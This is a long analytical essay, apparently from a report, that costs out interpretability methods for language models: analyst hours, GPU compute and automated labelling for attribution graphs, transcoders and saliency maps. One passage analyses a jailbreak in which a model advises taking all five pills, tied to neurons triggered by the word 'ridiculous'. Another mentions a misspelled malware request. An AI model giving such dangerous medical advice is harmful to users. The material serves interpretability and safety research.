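Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) estimates that explaining a behaviour takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer.

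These figures and the success rate of about one prompt in four are informal estimates by the people who developed the method. The hours are probably those of fast readers, as Lindsey and colleagues say the interface takes some time to learn. A safety auditor might also set a higher standard for a satisfying explanation than a researcher looking for interesting mechanisms.

Two later papers give similar figures, but both cite work by Lindsey and colleagues and add no new measurement. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. "Fully annotating" is a stronger claim than the original, which was about getting the overall picture.

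A proper time study would measure how long analysts take to get from a newly observed behaviour to a correct, tested hypothesis. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations listed this as an open question in *The Circuits Research Landscape* in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published such a study since.

Published case studies provide little information about analyst hours. One in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), by a single researcher, uses an attribution graph to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku says it doesn't know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student. It doesn't report how many hours the work took. The researcher also compared the prompt with versions about a graduate student and about the square root of 25, so the work covered more than the one graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes its graphs automatically for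 a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each one.

So the best available estimate is a rough one. If an attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a satisfying explanation takes 12 hours, of which nine go on failures. More generally, if a successful attempt takes t hours, a failed one takes f hours and a share s of attempts succeeds, then

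hours per satisfying explanation = t + f × (1 − s)/s

| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Success rate | Hours per satisfying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 1 in 4 | 12 |
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 1 in 4 | 9 |
| 3 hours | 10 minutes | 1 in 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 in 4 | 8 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 1 in 2 | 6 |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 1 in 10 | 30 |

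In the second row, the analyst reads a graph for two hours, finds nothing worth testing and skips the validation. In the third row, the analyst gives up after ten minutes. The third row is probably too optimistic, because an analyst who always stopped that early would also abandon some graphs that would have made sense after an hour, which would lower the success rate.

How quickly an analyst can recognise a failure depends on its cause. Ameisen and colleagues show a malware request disguised with misspellings and random capitals, where nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes. An experienced reader could see within minutes that there was nothing to trace. Failures that involve attention are less obvious. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph has a clean path from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model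 attended to the first "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before.

Some failures may take longer than successes. When the graph for the multiple-choice question about the Second World War was uninformative, Ameisen and colleagues kept investigating. They found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but still understood only part of the mechanism. If failures take six hours and successes three, the analyst time per satisfying explanation rises to 21 hours.

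All these figures are for short prompts. If 50 words took three hours and reading time grew in proportion to length, a 1,000-word prompt would take 60 hours per attempt. Reading time might grow more slowly, because a few positions in the text could account for most of the answer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists this too as an open question.

### From one prompt to a behaviour

*The Circuits Research Landscape* compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which are records of a single program run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Explaining a behaviour therefore requires reading several graphs. Five satisfying explanations at 12 hours each take 60 hours, although the later ones may go faster if some of the same features recur.

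Earlier circuit studies started with the whole behaviour. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect-object identification. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups with different functions. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), such analyses have typically taken substantial time and several researchers, who had to find patterns in large volumes of experimental results and write prompts to test each idea.

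The prompts alone took a lot of work, and the results could depend on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a task in which the model completes a year with a later one. The circuit researchers find can change substantially depending on whether the year in the comparison prompt ends in 01 or 00.

Larger models were not easier to interpret. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to learn how it chooses the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. The techniques scaled well enough to find attention heads that promote the correct letter. But when the team changed the option labels, they found that their account only partly explained how those heads recognise the correct option.

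Software has since taken over part of this work. *MechRL* (2026) divides circuit discovery into choosing a behaviour, choosing the units of the circuit and removing the units that the behaviour doesn't depend on. Methods such as ACDC automate the removal, but a person still has to interpret the units that remain.

Lindsey and colleagues say that reading an attribution graph takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch. That is plausible, since researchers can draw hypotheses from the graph that they would otherwise have to guess and test one at a time. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a graph covers only one sentence, while Wang and colleagues explained a task across many.

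### The labour before the first graph

The hourly figures leave out the people who built the tools. Anthropic's two 2025 papers on circuit tracing list the same 27 authors and acknowledge other teams for training the models and running the computers. The author lists don't show how much time each person contributed, which may have ranged from a few days to more than a year.

Suppose the 27 authors worked for an average of six months each. At 1,800 working hours a year, that makes 24,300 hours, enough to produce about 2,000 satisfying explanations at 12 hours each. If a team produced only 200 explanations, the engineering would add about 120 hours to each, ten times the analyst's 12 hours.

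Later developers can avoid much of this engineering work. Since Anthropic released its open-source tools in May 2025, anyone with a supported model has been able to start from a working library and interface. By August of that year, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, so the work of building the software is spread across many uses, although nobody knows how many of those graphs were read in full. Other groups repeated part of the engineering. EleutherAI wrote its own attribution graph library, and Goodfire built another version for internal use.

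A new model still needs a new dictionary, and training one takes skilled labour as well as computing power. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the sparsity penalty, the constant inside the penalty's tanh and the learning rate interact in complex ways, and that bad settings can leave many features that never activate. Adding a term to the training objective can keep features active, but it can also make a run look better than it is, because the revived features may contribute nothing useful. Someone therefore has to monitor the run layer by layer.

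Analysts also spend time on experiments that don't work out. The group tried fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced its MLPs. The predictions moved closer to the original model's, but the replacement score, which measures how much influence the graph can trace back to the prompt, fell from 0.723 to 0.705, and the group dropped the idea. A developer who adopts a published method saves this time, but may need to experiment again if the method fails on a larger model.

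### Reading a saliency map

A saliency map needs no labels or supernodes. A reader can take in the ten or so numbers for the Dallas prompt in a few seconds. Reading a 1,000-token prompt (about 750 words) with the important words highlighted takes about three minutes at 250 words a minute. This estimate is based on ordinary reading speed because published user studies rarely measure how long people spend on a map.

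The benefit of those minutes to a reader is less certain. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people group the words of a text before a method scores them. Ten participants used it to make explanations, and in 64% of the later comparisons people rated the human-made ones most helpful. Some manual grouping therefore seems worthwhile for attribution too, but the ratings don't show that anyone understood the model better. The user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which tested an interface for explaining language models, was also limited to subjective ratings and short sessions.

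People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. In 2020, Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. One of the methods they tested was LIME, an older perturbation method that works much like ContextCite. LIME helped people predict a model that used tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it helped with text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

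Explanations can also make it harder to catch a model's mistakes. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people solved tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations did not improve their joint results, but made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Both studies used older classifiers and neither tested gradient saliency on a large language model, so they justify caution but not a firm conclusion.

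Saliency has a large advantage in reading time. At three minutes a map, only one map in 240 would have to be useful to match the 12 hours for a satisfying circuit. But analysts usually notice when they can't make sense of an attribution graph, while a misleading saliency map can look as convincing as a good one, so it is hard to tell which map is the useful one.

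## Using language models in place of analysts

Reading an attribution graph involves naming its features and sorting them into supernodes. A language model can do both for cents, while an analyst needs an hour or two. How much of that time the model saves depends on how often it gets a name or group wrong and whether anyone notices the errors.

### How a model names a feature

In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe individual neurons in GPT-2, and later projects have mostly kept their method. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. They ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a short description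 of what the passages had in common.

The choice of passages affects the name. Names based only on the strongest examples were precise but failed on text where the feature was weakly active, while names based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context are likely to get poor names either way.

Bills and colleagues scored a name by having GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity. This method, called simulation, uses a lot of tokens, so Paulo and colleagues proposed shorter tests. In detection, the scoring model picks out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones on which the feature is active. On 81 names that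 people had also rated, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The shorter tests therefore seem to be about as good as simulation.

These tests check when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its name scored only 0.6 on detection. They also strengthened features and checked whether the resulting text made the name easier to guess. Many features that scored poorly on the ordinary tests did well on this one.

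A high score doesn't prove that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that such scores can be similar for a trained model and one with random weights. Some saliency methods had failed a similar test on image classifiers.

### What the names cost

In 2024 EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, estimated that naming 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods (presumably those of Bills and colleagues) would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. EleutherAI's own software would do the job for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

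Paulo and colleagues later gave a price of $200 per million names, or $0.0002 each. Prices have not fallen much since. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which has a model describe features in a structured language, reports $0.00017 to $0.00021 per feature with GPT-4o-mini for its own method and two ordinary ones. With the larger GPT-4o, the price is $0.0028 to $0.0035.

The newest figure is higher because it covers more work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which tests each feature's name. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the name if the results contradict it. With GPT-4o-mini, this costs $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as writing a name in one pass. Larger models bring the cost to just under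 $0.13 per feature.

The table multiplies these prices out for a dictionary the size of Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for the reference model's.

| Task | Per feature | 30 million features | 100 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming by earlier methods, EleutherAI's estimate | $0.13 | $4 million | $13 million |
| Naming in one go, Paulo and colleagues | $0.0002 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Naming in one go with GPT-4o | $0.0028–0.0035 | $85,000–106,000 | $282,000–353,000 |
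| Naming with InterpAgent and GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $180,000 | $600,000 |
| Naming with InterpAgent and larger models | under $0.13 | under $3.9 million | under $13 million |
| Scoring a name by detection with Llama 70B | $0.0059 | $176,000 | $588,000 |

Training the reference model's cross-layer transcoder would cost $4.5 million even at a dollar per H100-hour, so $20,000 for names adds very little. Scoring every name by detection costs about 30 times as much as writing it. Simulation would cost far more. Paulo and colleagues estimate that predicting one token at a time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $2.19 per feature, which comes to $219 million for the whole dictionary. Scoring a random 10,000 names by detection costs only $59 and shows how good the names are on average, but not which of the other names are wrong.

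InterpAgent corrected some poor names. One feature responds to informal French, but its original label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". However, the main evidence for the system is weak. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's original name with its revised ones on seven measures. A revised name came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The system makes up to four revisions per feature. With four, a revised name would come first 80% of the time even if all five names were equally good and ranked at random. The system also uses the same measures to decide what to revise, which gives the revised names a further advantage.

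These prices exclude the cost of finding the example passages. On 10 million tokens, 30% of the features in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features per layer were active no more than 200 times, including 15% that were never active. A larger dictionary needs more text. With 100 features active per token, 10 million tokens give the reference model's 100 million features an average of ten examples each. A billion tokens would raise the average to 1,000, though rare features would still have far fewer. Running the model and all the transcoder's encoders over a billion tokens takes about 2,200 H100-hours, or $22,000 at $10 an hour, which is slightly more than the cost of generating the names.

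A developer who wants to explain particular outputs can save money by naming only the features that appear in a graph. Patel and colleagues report that naming and grouping the 585 features in a graph cost about $0.60, or a tenth of a cent per feature. The $20,000 needed to name every feature would pay for about 33,000 such graphs, and more if the developer reuses the names of features that recur.

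The developer could spend some of the savings on better feature names. If pruning leaves 1,000 features in the graph of a 100-token prompt on the reference model, revising all their names with InterpAgent and a larger model costs under $130. Patel and colleagues took their example passages from Neuronpedia, which stores them for public dictionaries, but a developer with a new model would have to search the text for them first.

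### Sorting features into supernodes

Three systems now automate the grouping that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. Each uses different evidence about what a feature does.

Patel and colleagues group features by text descriptions, which GPT-5 mini writes from five example passages per feature and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the explained model's top three predictions, and proposes supernodes. Further calls assign the remaining features in batches of 50, and a last call merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. The grouping doesn't use the features' layers, positions or connections, all of which a human reader would use. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and a dense graph costs $0.60. At a wage of $60 an hour, $0.60 would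 pay for 36 seconds of an analyst's time.

Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting, published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, groups features by how they behave on new prompts. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Fixed rules then sort the features by where their activity peaks. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, while one that peaks on small words just before "capital" goes into a group called "Say (capital)". A researcher can trace every assignment to a numerical threshold, which is not possible when a language model does the sorting. The process, including computing the graph, takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on an L4, a small data-centre GPU. If an L4 rents for $1 an hour, that costs 23 to 40 cents.

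In ADAG, Arora and colleagues use gradients to calculate how much each input token contributed to the activity of each neuron in a graph, and how much that neuron contributed to each candidate output. They then group neurons that have similar profiles across a set of prompts. Language models propose several names for each group and score them by simulation, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the best ones into a short label.

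The computing cost per prompt is low. Tracing 10,000 addition prompts on Llama 3.1 8B took about six hours on four H100s. That is 8.6 seconds of H100 time per prompt, which costs 2.4 cents at $10 per H100-hour. The calls to Claude cost extra, but their number depends mainly on the number of groups. With 64 groups, two kinds of name and 20 candidates for each, the whole set of prompts requires writing and scoring 2,560 candidate names.

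### Comparisons with human annotators

The machine-made groups do as well as human ones or better on automatic scores. Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in the 15 hand-annotated circuit-tracer graphs. In one test, a judge model read a group's description and had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. In another test, the judge had to pick from ten passages the five that activate features in the group. It scored 82% with both kinds of group.

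The passage test is the fairer of the two. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing written descriptions, so a test in which a judge matches written descriptions favours those groups. People may also have grouped features for reasons the descriptions don't include, such as their place in the graph.

Arora and colleagues compared a model's names with an expert's for eight groups of neurons that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt. The model's names for what activates each group scored 0.77 on average, and the expert's scored 0.78. For the group's effect on the output, the model's names scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. But the model's score is for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same test, so it isn't clear that a typical name from the model would beat the expert's.

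Birardi and Paulo's test is stronger because it changes the model's behaviour. When they repeated the swaps to "Austin" with automatic groups, the swap worked for 40 of the 49 states, compared with 38 for the hand-made Dallas groups. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states, the automatic groups succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for the most influential features.

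The 72.8% rate depends on trying seven combinations of groups for each pair and searching for a strength that works. With all the groups at one fixed strength, the rate was 31.4%. The random features were also tested with a search over strengths, so the groups do contain real information. But a user can't expect them to work on the first attempt.

Results also varied by topic. With the full search, the method replaced one author with another in 78% of cases and one company founder with another in 42%, but one painter's first name with another in only 19%. The result on paintings was poor partly because a feature for "Claude" in a graph about Monet also represents many other people named Claude.

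Random features removed the original answer almost as often as the labelled groups did (83% versus 93% of the time in the state capital test). So if an answer disappears when someone suppresses a supernode, that is weak evidence that the supernode's label is right. Producing a specific new answer is much better evidence.

### When a plausible label is wrong

Most of these tests use questions whose answers researchers already know. Patel and colleagues' result of 97 out of 100 on the capital prompts is good, but the pipeline's instructions suit that task well. They tell GPT-5 mini to prefer a name like "say California" to "say a place", and to lean towards keeping groups for neighbouring states. GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt, from which it could infer that Texas matters, and its training data may include the Dallas example, public since March 2025. Concern about these outside clues should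 be limited, however, because the instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions, and the groups did affect Gemma's answers.

The same pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. On about 200 addition prompts, it should have found something like the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 12 of its 1,885 supernode names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, or to numbers in general. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge model still matched features to supernodes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The groups were coherent but did not explain the calculation. Patel and colleagues could recognise the failure because they knew what the graph should contain, but with an unfamiliar behaviour, the high score would have suggested that the pipeline had worked.

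ADAG's labels had a different problem in a test on harmful medical advice. In the prompt, an impatient user has five pills left and has forgotten which one to take next, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons involved into 20 groups, then switched individual groups off or doubled their activity and generated 50 answers each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was harmful, and it rated 28% as harmful when no group was changed.

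| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful answers, group switched off | Harmful answers, activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The model gives far more dangerous advice without the "pills safety redirect" group, as the group's label suggests. The group triggered by the word "ridiculous" is a useful discovery because few people would have guessed that this word made the jailbreak work.

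Two other labels suggest the opposite of what their groups do. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made the model less safe, but it eliminated the harmful answers. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made the model safer, but it doubled the share of harmful answers. The label "urgent medication reminders" is doubtful too, since Arora and colleagues think this group handles instruction-following in general. A label based partly on what activates the neurons can suggest the wrong effect, because a group can respond to talk of safety without making the model safer. Without the experiment, the labels would have misled readers about at least two of the five groups.

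### The work left for a person

Automation reduces the time analysts spend reading. Suppose a three-hour attempt consists of two hours of reading and one hour of validation. At a success rate of one in four, removing all of the reading would cut the analyst time per satisfying explanation from 12 hours to four. If the analyst needs half an hour per attempt to check the machine's labels, the total rises to six hours. If mistakes in the labels also halve the success rate, the total returns to 12 hours. Nobody seems to have measured how automatic annotation affects the success rate.

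Checking a random sample of the labels is not enough to make a particular explanation reliable. An analyst who checks 60 random labels and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all labels are wrong. But if 5% are wrong, an explanation that relies on ten labels has a 40% chance of including at least one wrong one, assuming that the mistakes are independent. The analyst therefore has to check the labels that the explanation depends on. This takes a minute per label, or longer if a label is wrong in a way that example passages don't reveal, as with the pills.

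Software can run experiments too. Birardi and Paulo's full set of tests on the state capitals took 17 hours on eight H100s, or about three minutes of H100 time per pair of states, including the random controls. No one had to judge the results, because the correct capital of every state was known in advance. When the mechanism is unknown, someone still has to decide which change in the output would count against the explanation.

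Automation may help most with finding graphs worth a person's attention. Patel and colleagues annotated the graphs of 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, at $0.05 each or about $50 in total. GPT-5.4 then rated every graph on criteria such as hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves and found two interesting.

In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water. When Patel and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been planning ahead. In the other example, about an Academy Award for a film, the graph had separate groups for several award categories that the model could have named.

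At half an hour per graph, reading ten graphs to find two good ones takes two and a half hours per good graph. That compares well with 12 hours, but the good graphs are leads that still need validation, and nobody read the other 990 to see what the judge had missed. Discarding 99% of the graphs works for a researcher looking for any interesting mechanism, but not for an auditor who has to explain one particular answer.

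### Models trained to describe internal activity

A developer can also train a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English, without using the dictionary or the graph. Arora and colleagues mention this as an alternative to systems like theirs, citing work on activation oracles by Karvonen and colleagues.

Some earlier methods needed no training. In one version, described by Paulo and colleagues, a researcher asks the model under study what a placeholder word means and inserts a feature's activity at that word's position, so the model's answer describes the feature. A natural-language autoencoder extends this idea by adding a second model to reconstruct the original activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out important information produces a poor reconstruction, so reconstruction quality can be used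 to score descriptions without human labels.

Such a system's compute goes mainly to one training run. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a copy of the reference model on 100 million tokens of questions and answers about its own activity. At 1.07 H100-hours per million tokens, training would take 107 H100-hours, compared with 4.5 million for the cross-layer transcoder. A query with 200 tokens of question and answer would take about a quarter of a second of H100 time. The 100 million tokens are a guess, and the estimate leaves out the work of producing the training examples. But even 100 times as much training would take less than 1% of the transcoder's compute.

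A trained explainer's answers are harder to check than a graph. When a graph contains a "Texas" group, an analyst can look at its features and suppress them. An explainer might report "Texas" because the activity contains "Texas", or because the activity contains only "Dallas" and the explainer added the state from its own training. In the second case, the report would be wrong about the model even though Dallas is in Texas. A correct answer still describes only the activity at one place in the model and doesn't show whether that activity affected the output. To test that, the analyst would have to change the activity and run the model again.

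## Cost per usable explanation, compared

The formula D/M + (G + A)/s gives a total only if every term is in dollars, which requires hourly rates for an H100 and an analyst.

H100 rental prices vary with the kind of contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from specialised cloud companies in mid-October 2026, and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised prices. One-year contracts cost less, though their price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a higher price, $5.97 an hour, for prepaid blocks of capacity from Amazon. The totals below use $3 an hour.

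We price the analyst's time at $120 an hour, or $2 a minute. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of computer and information research scientists at about $141,000 in May 2024. Benefits make up roughly 30% of what private US employers spend on staff, so the total is about $201,000 a year, or $112 an hour over 1,800 hours. We rounded up to $120 to allow a little for equipment. Leading AI companies pay their researchers far more, so the sensitivity table also includes a rate of $500 an hour.

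### The totals for the reference model

The other assumptions are these:

- Each prompt has 100 tokens, and the developer wants to explain one output token.
- A person spends one minute on each attribution map. Every map also gets the 20-step deletion test, and half of the maps are usable. The half is a guess.
- The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes 4.5 million H100-hours to train, and each graph takes 21 minutes of H100 time, the upper bound.
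- An analyst spends three hours on each CLT graph, and one attempt in four succeeds.
- A language model names and groups 1,000 features for $1, at the price Patel and colleagues reported. The analyst still spends an hour and a half per attempt on checking and validation.
- A neuron graph takes 57 minutes of H100 time. That is the 8.6 seconds that Arora and colleagues needed for an addition prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model, multiplied by 40 for the size of the reference model and by 10 for a longer prompt.
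- Neuron graphs take as much human time as annotated CLT graphs and succeed as often, because nobody has measured either.

| Method | Fixed cost | Computation per prompt | Human time per prompt | Total for 1 usable explanation | Total for 1,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | $0 | $0.002 | 1 minute | $4 | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | $0 | $0.006 | 1 minute | $4 | $4,000 | $401,000 |
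| Perturbation (ContextCite, 256 calls) | $0 | $0.03 | 1 minute | $4 | $4,100 | $406,000 |
| CLT graph read by a person | $13.5 million | $1.07 | 3 hours | $13.5 million | $14.9 million | $158 million |
| CLT graph annotated by a model | $13.5 million | $2.07 | 1.5 hours | $13.5 million | $14.2 million | $86 million |
| Neuron graph annotated by a model | $0 | $4 | 1.5 hours | $736 | $736,000 | $74 million |

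The three attribution methods cost almost the same. Before the deletion test, perturbation takes over 100 times as much computation as saliency, but it still costs only three cents, while a minute of the reader's time costs two dollars. On short prompts, a developer can therefore ignore the price of computation and choose among the methods based on accuracy and access to the model.

The $4 cost of a single map applies only if the model is already loaded. Someone who has to reserve 16 H100s for an hour pays $48 before making the first map.

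The methods in these rows also answer different questions. Spending the $4 in the first three rows would not help a developer who needs to know whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin.

### Which cost dominates

Each usable explanation from a CLT graph read by a person costs $1,440 in analyst time and $4 in computation, plus a share of the dictionary's cost. That share exceeds the cost of analyst time until the developer has about 9,300 usable explanations.

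At 12 hours each, 9,300 explanations would take one analyst 62 years. A team of ten would produce about 1,500 a year, and the dictionary would add $9,000 to the cost of each. Analyst time is the larger cost in the long run, but a frontier-size model will probably be replaced before a team produces enough explanations to reach that point. The last column of the table is even less realistic for hand-read graphs, since 100,000 of them would take one analyst 667 years.

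On small models, analyst time is the larger cost. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT on Gemma 2 2B takes 210 H100-hours, which at $3 an hour costs $630, less than half the cost of analyst time for one usable explanation. The 3,844 hours for the 9B model cost about $11,500, as much as the analyst time for eight explanations. Most published circuit work uses models of about this size, so researchers who find that reading is the bottleneck are right about their own work, but the same isn't true of the reference model.

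Having a language model annotate the graphs halves the analyst's hours and saves about $700 per usable explanation. At 1,000 explanations, this cuts the total cost by only 5%, because most of that cost is the dictionary. Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions that year, so their ratio is not stable. But changes in language model prices hardly matter, because even at ten times the price, annotation would add only $10 to an attempt on which the analyst's time costs $180.

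Computation can become the largest marginal cost when prompts are long. A full graph for 1,000 tokens takes up to 36 H100-hours, or $107, compared with $360 for three hours of an analyst's time. The computation grows with the square of the prompt length, so it costs more than the analyst above about 1,800 tokens if the reading time stays the same. If the backward passes take only a twelfth of the upper bound, that threshold rises to about 6,400 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the upper bound is nearly $11,000 per attempt, and the table of edges takes up 8 TB.

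Reading time probably increases with prompt length. If it grows in proportion, computation costs more than the analyst's time only above about 34,000 tokens, where each attempt would already take an analyst 1,000 hours. The adaptive algorithm, which explores only the most influential features, costs at most about $8 per 1,000 tokens. Even if reading took only three hours, computation with this algorithm wouldn't cost more than the analyst's time until about 44,000 tokens. A developer who wants to explain answers about long documents would therefore have to use adaptive graphs and accept that they miss some paths.

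### Where one method overtakes another

A CLT graph costs more than a saliency map no matter how many explanations are produced, because its fixed and marginal costs are both higher. The neuron graph is a closer competitor to the CLT graph, since it also shows intermediate steps.

If both methods succeed equally often, the annotated CLT graph is only $8 cheaper per usable explanation than the neuron graph, so it would take about 1.7 million explanations to recover the cost of the dictionary. The financial case for a CLT therefore depends on a higher success rate. If neuron graphs succeed once in eight attempts, half as often as CLT graphs, they cost $1,472 per usable explanation, and the savings from using a CLT cover the dictionary's cost after about 18,000 explanations. If neuron graphs succeed once in 20 attempts, that number falls to about 4,600.

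For a developer who expects 1,000 usable explanations from a model, the CLT is cheaper only if neuron graphs succeed less than once in 77 attempts.

Ameisen and colleagues say that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the circuits enough to justify the investment, but that the same procedure still gives useful insights with neurons or per-layer transcoders instead. Both claims are plausible for the models they studied. Their measurements favour CLTs over neurons, but the choice on a frontier-size model depends on how often each option gives an analyst a satisfying explanation, and nobody has reported that.

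### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for a CLT graph read by a person. The last column gives the number of usable explanations at which the combined cost of analyst time and graph computation equals the cost of the dictionary.

| Assumption | Fixed cost | Cost per explanation, 1,000 made | Cost per explanation, 100,000 made | Explanations until the costs are equal |
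|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | $13.5 million | $14,900 | $1,580 | 9,300 |
| Ideal sparse kernels | $0.27 million | $1,700 | $1,450 | 185 |
| Sparse kernels after a third of the run | $4.7 million | $6,100 | $1,490 | 3,200 |
| Per-layer transcoders | $0.53 million | $2,000 | $1,450 | 360 |
| Half of attempts succeed | $13.5 million | $14,200 | $860 | 18,700 |
| New CLT for each of four releases | $54 million | $55,400 | $1,980 | 37,400 |
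| Training takes seven times as long | $94.5 million | $95,900 | $2,390 | 65,000 |
| H100s at $5.97 an hour | $26.9 million | $28,300 | $1,720 | 18,500 |
| Analysts at $500 an hour | $13.5 million | $19,500 | $6,140 | 2,200 |

Sparse kernels make the most difference to a developer with 1,000 explanations to produce. In the ideal case, the dictionary is no longer a major expense, and the analysts become the main cost after fewer than 200 explanations. The ideal case is unlikely, but even the less favourable case cuts the cost per explanation by more than half.

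Per-layer transcoders save nearly as much without any special software. Their row is based on an analyst reading the graphs just as quickly, which is optimistic because the paths were much longer in the Copenhagen example. If the extra steps doubled the reading and validation time, an explanation would cost about $3,400, still less than a quarter of the CLT figure.

A higher success rate barely lowers the cost of producing 1,000 explanations but nearly halves the cost of producing 100,000. A small audit team would therefore gain most from cheaper training, while a company that wanted explanations at industrial scale would gain more from better graphs.

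The row with four releases spreads the same 1,000 explanations over four models trained from scratch. If a new model comes out every six months, the team of ten analysts produces 750 explanations per dictionary, and the dictionary cost per explanation rises to $18,000. Fine-tuning the old dictionary, where possible, would cost much less.

The slow-training row is the most worrying because it matches the timed run by Draye and colleagues. A frontier developer would probably use its chips more efficiently, but would also have to split the CLT across thousands of them.

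The table leaves out the cost of engineers' time. A developer who had to repeat the 24,300 hours assumed earlier for building the tools would spend $2.9 million. That would add about a fifth to the cost of a $13.5 million dictionary, but with ideal sparse kernels it would be more than ten times the cost of training the dictionary.

Under favorable assumptions (ideal kernels, annotation by a model and success in half of all attempts), 1,000 explanations cost about $630 each. That is still over 150 times the price of a saliency map, and nearly 60% of it pays for human time.

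### Dictionaries and cheaper methods on the same task

A method that takes more resources can be worth using if its results are more useful. The best evidence on whether they are comes from tests that compare it with a less demanding method on the same task, and the more demanding method has often done worse.

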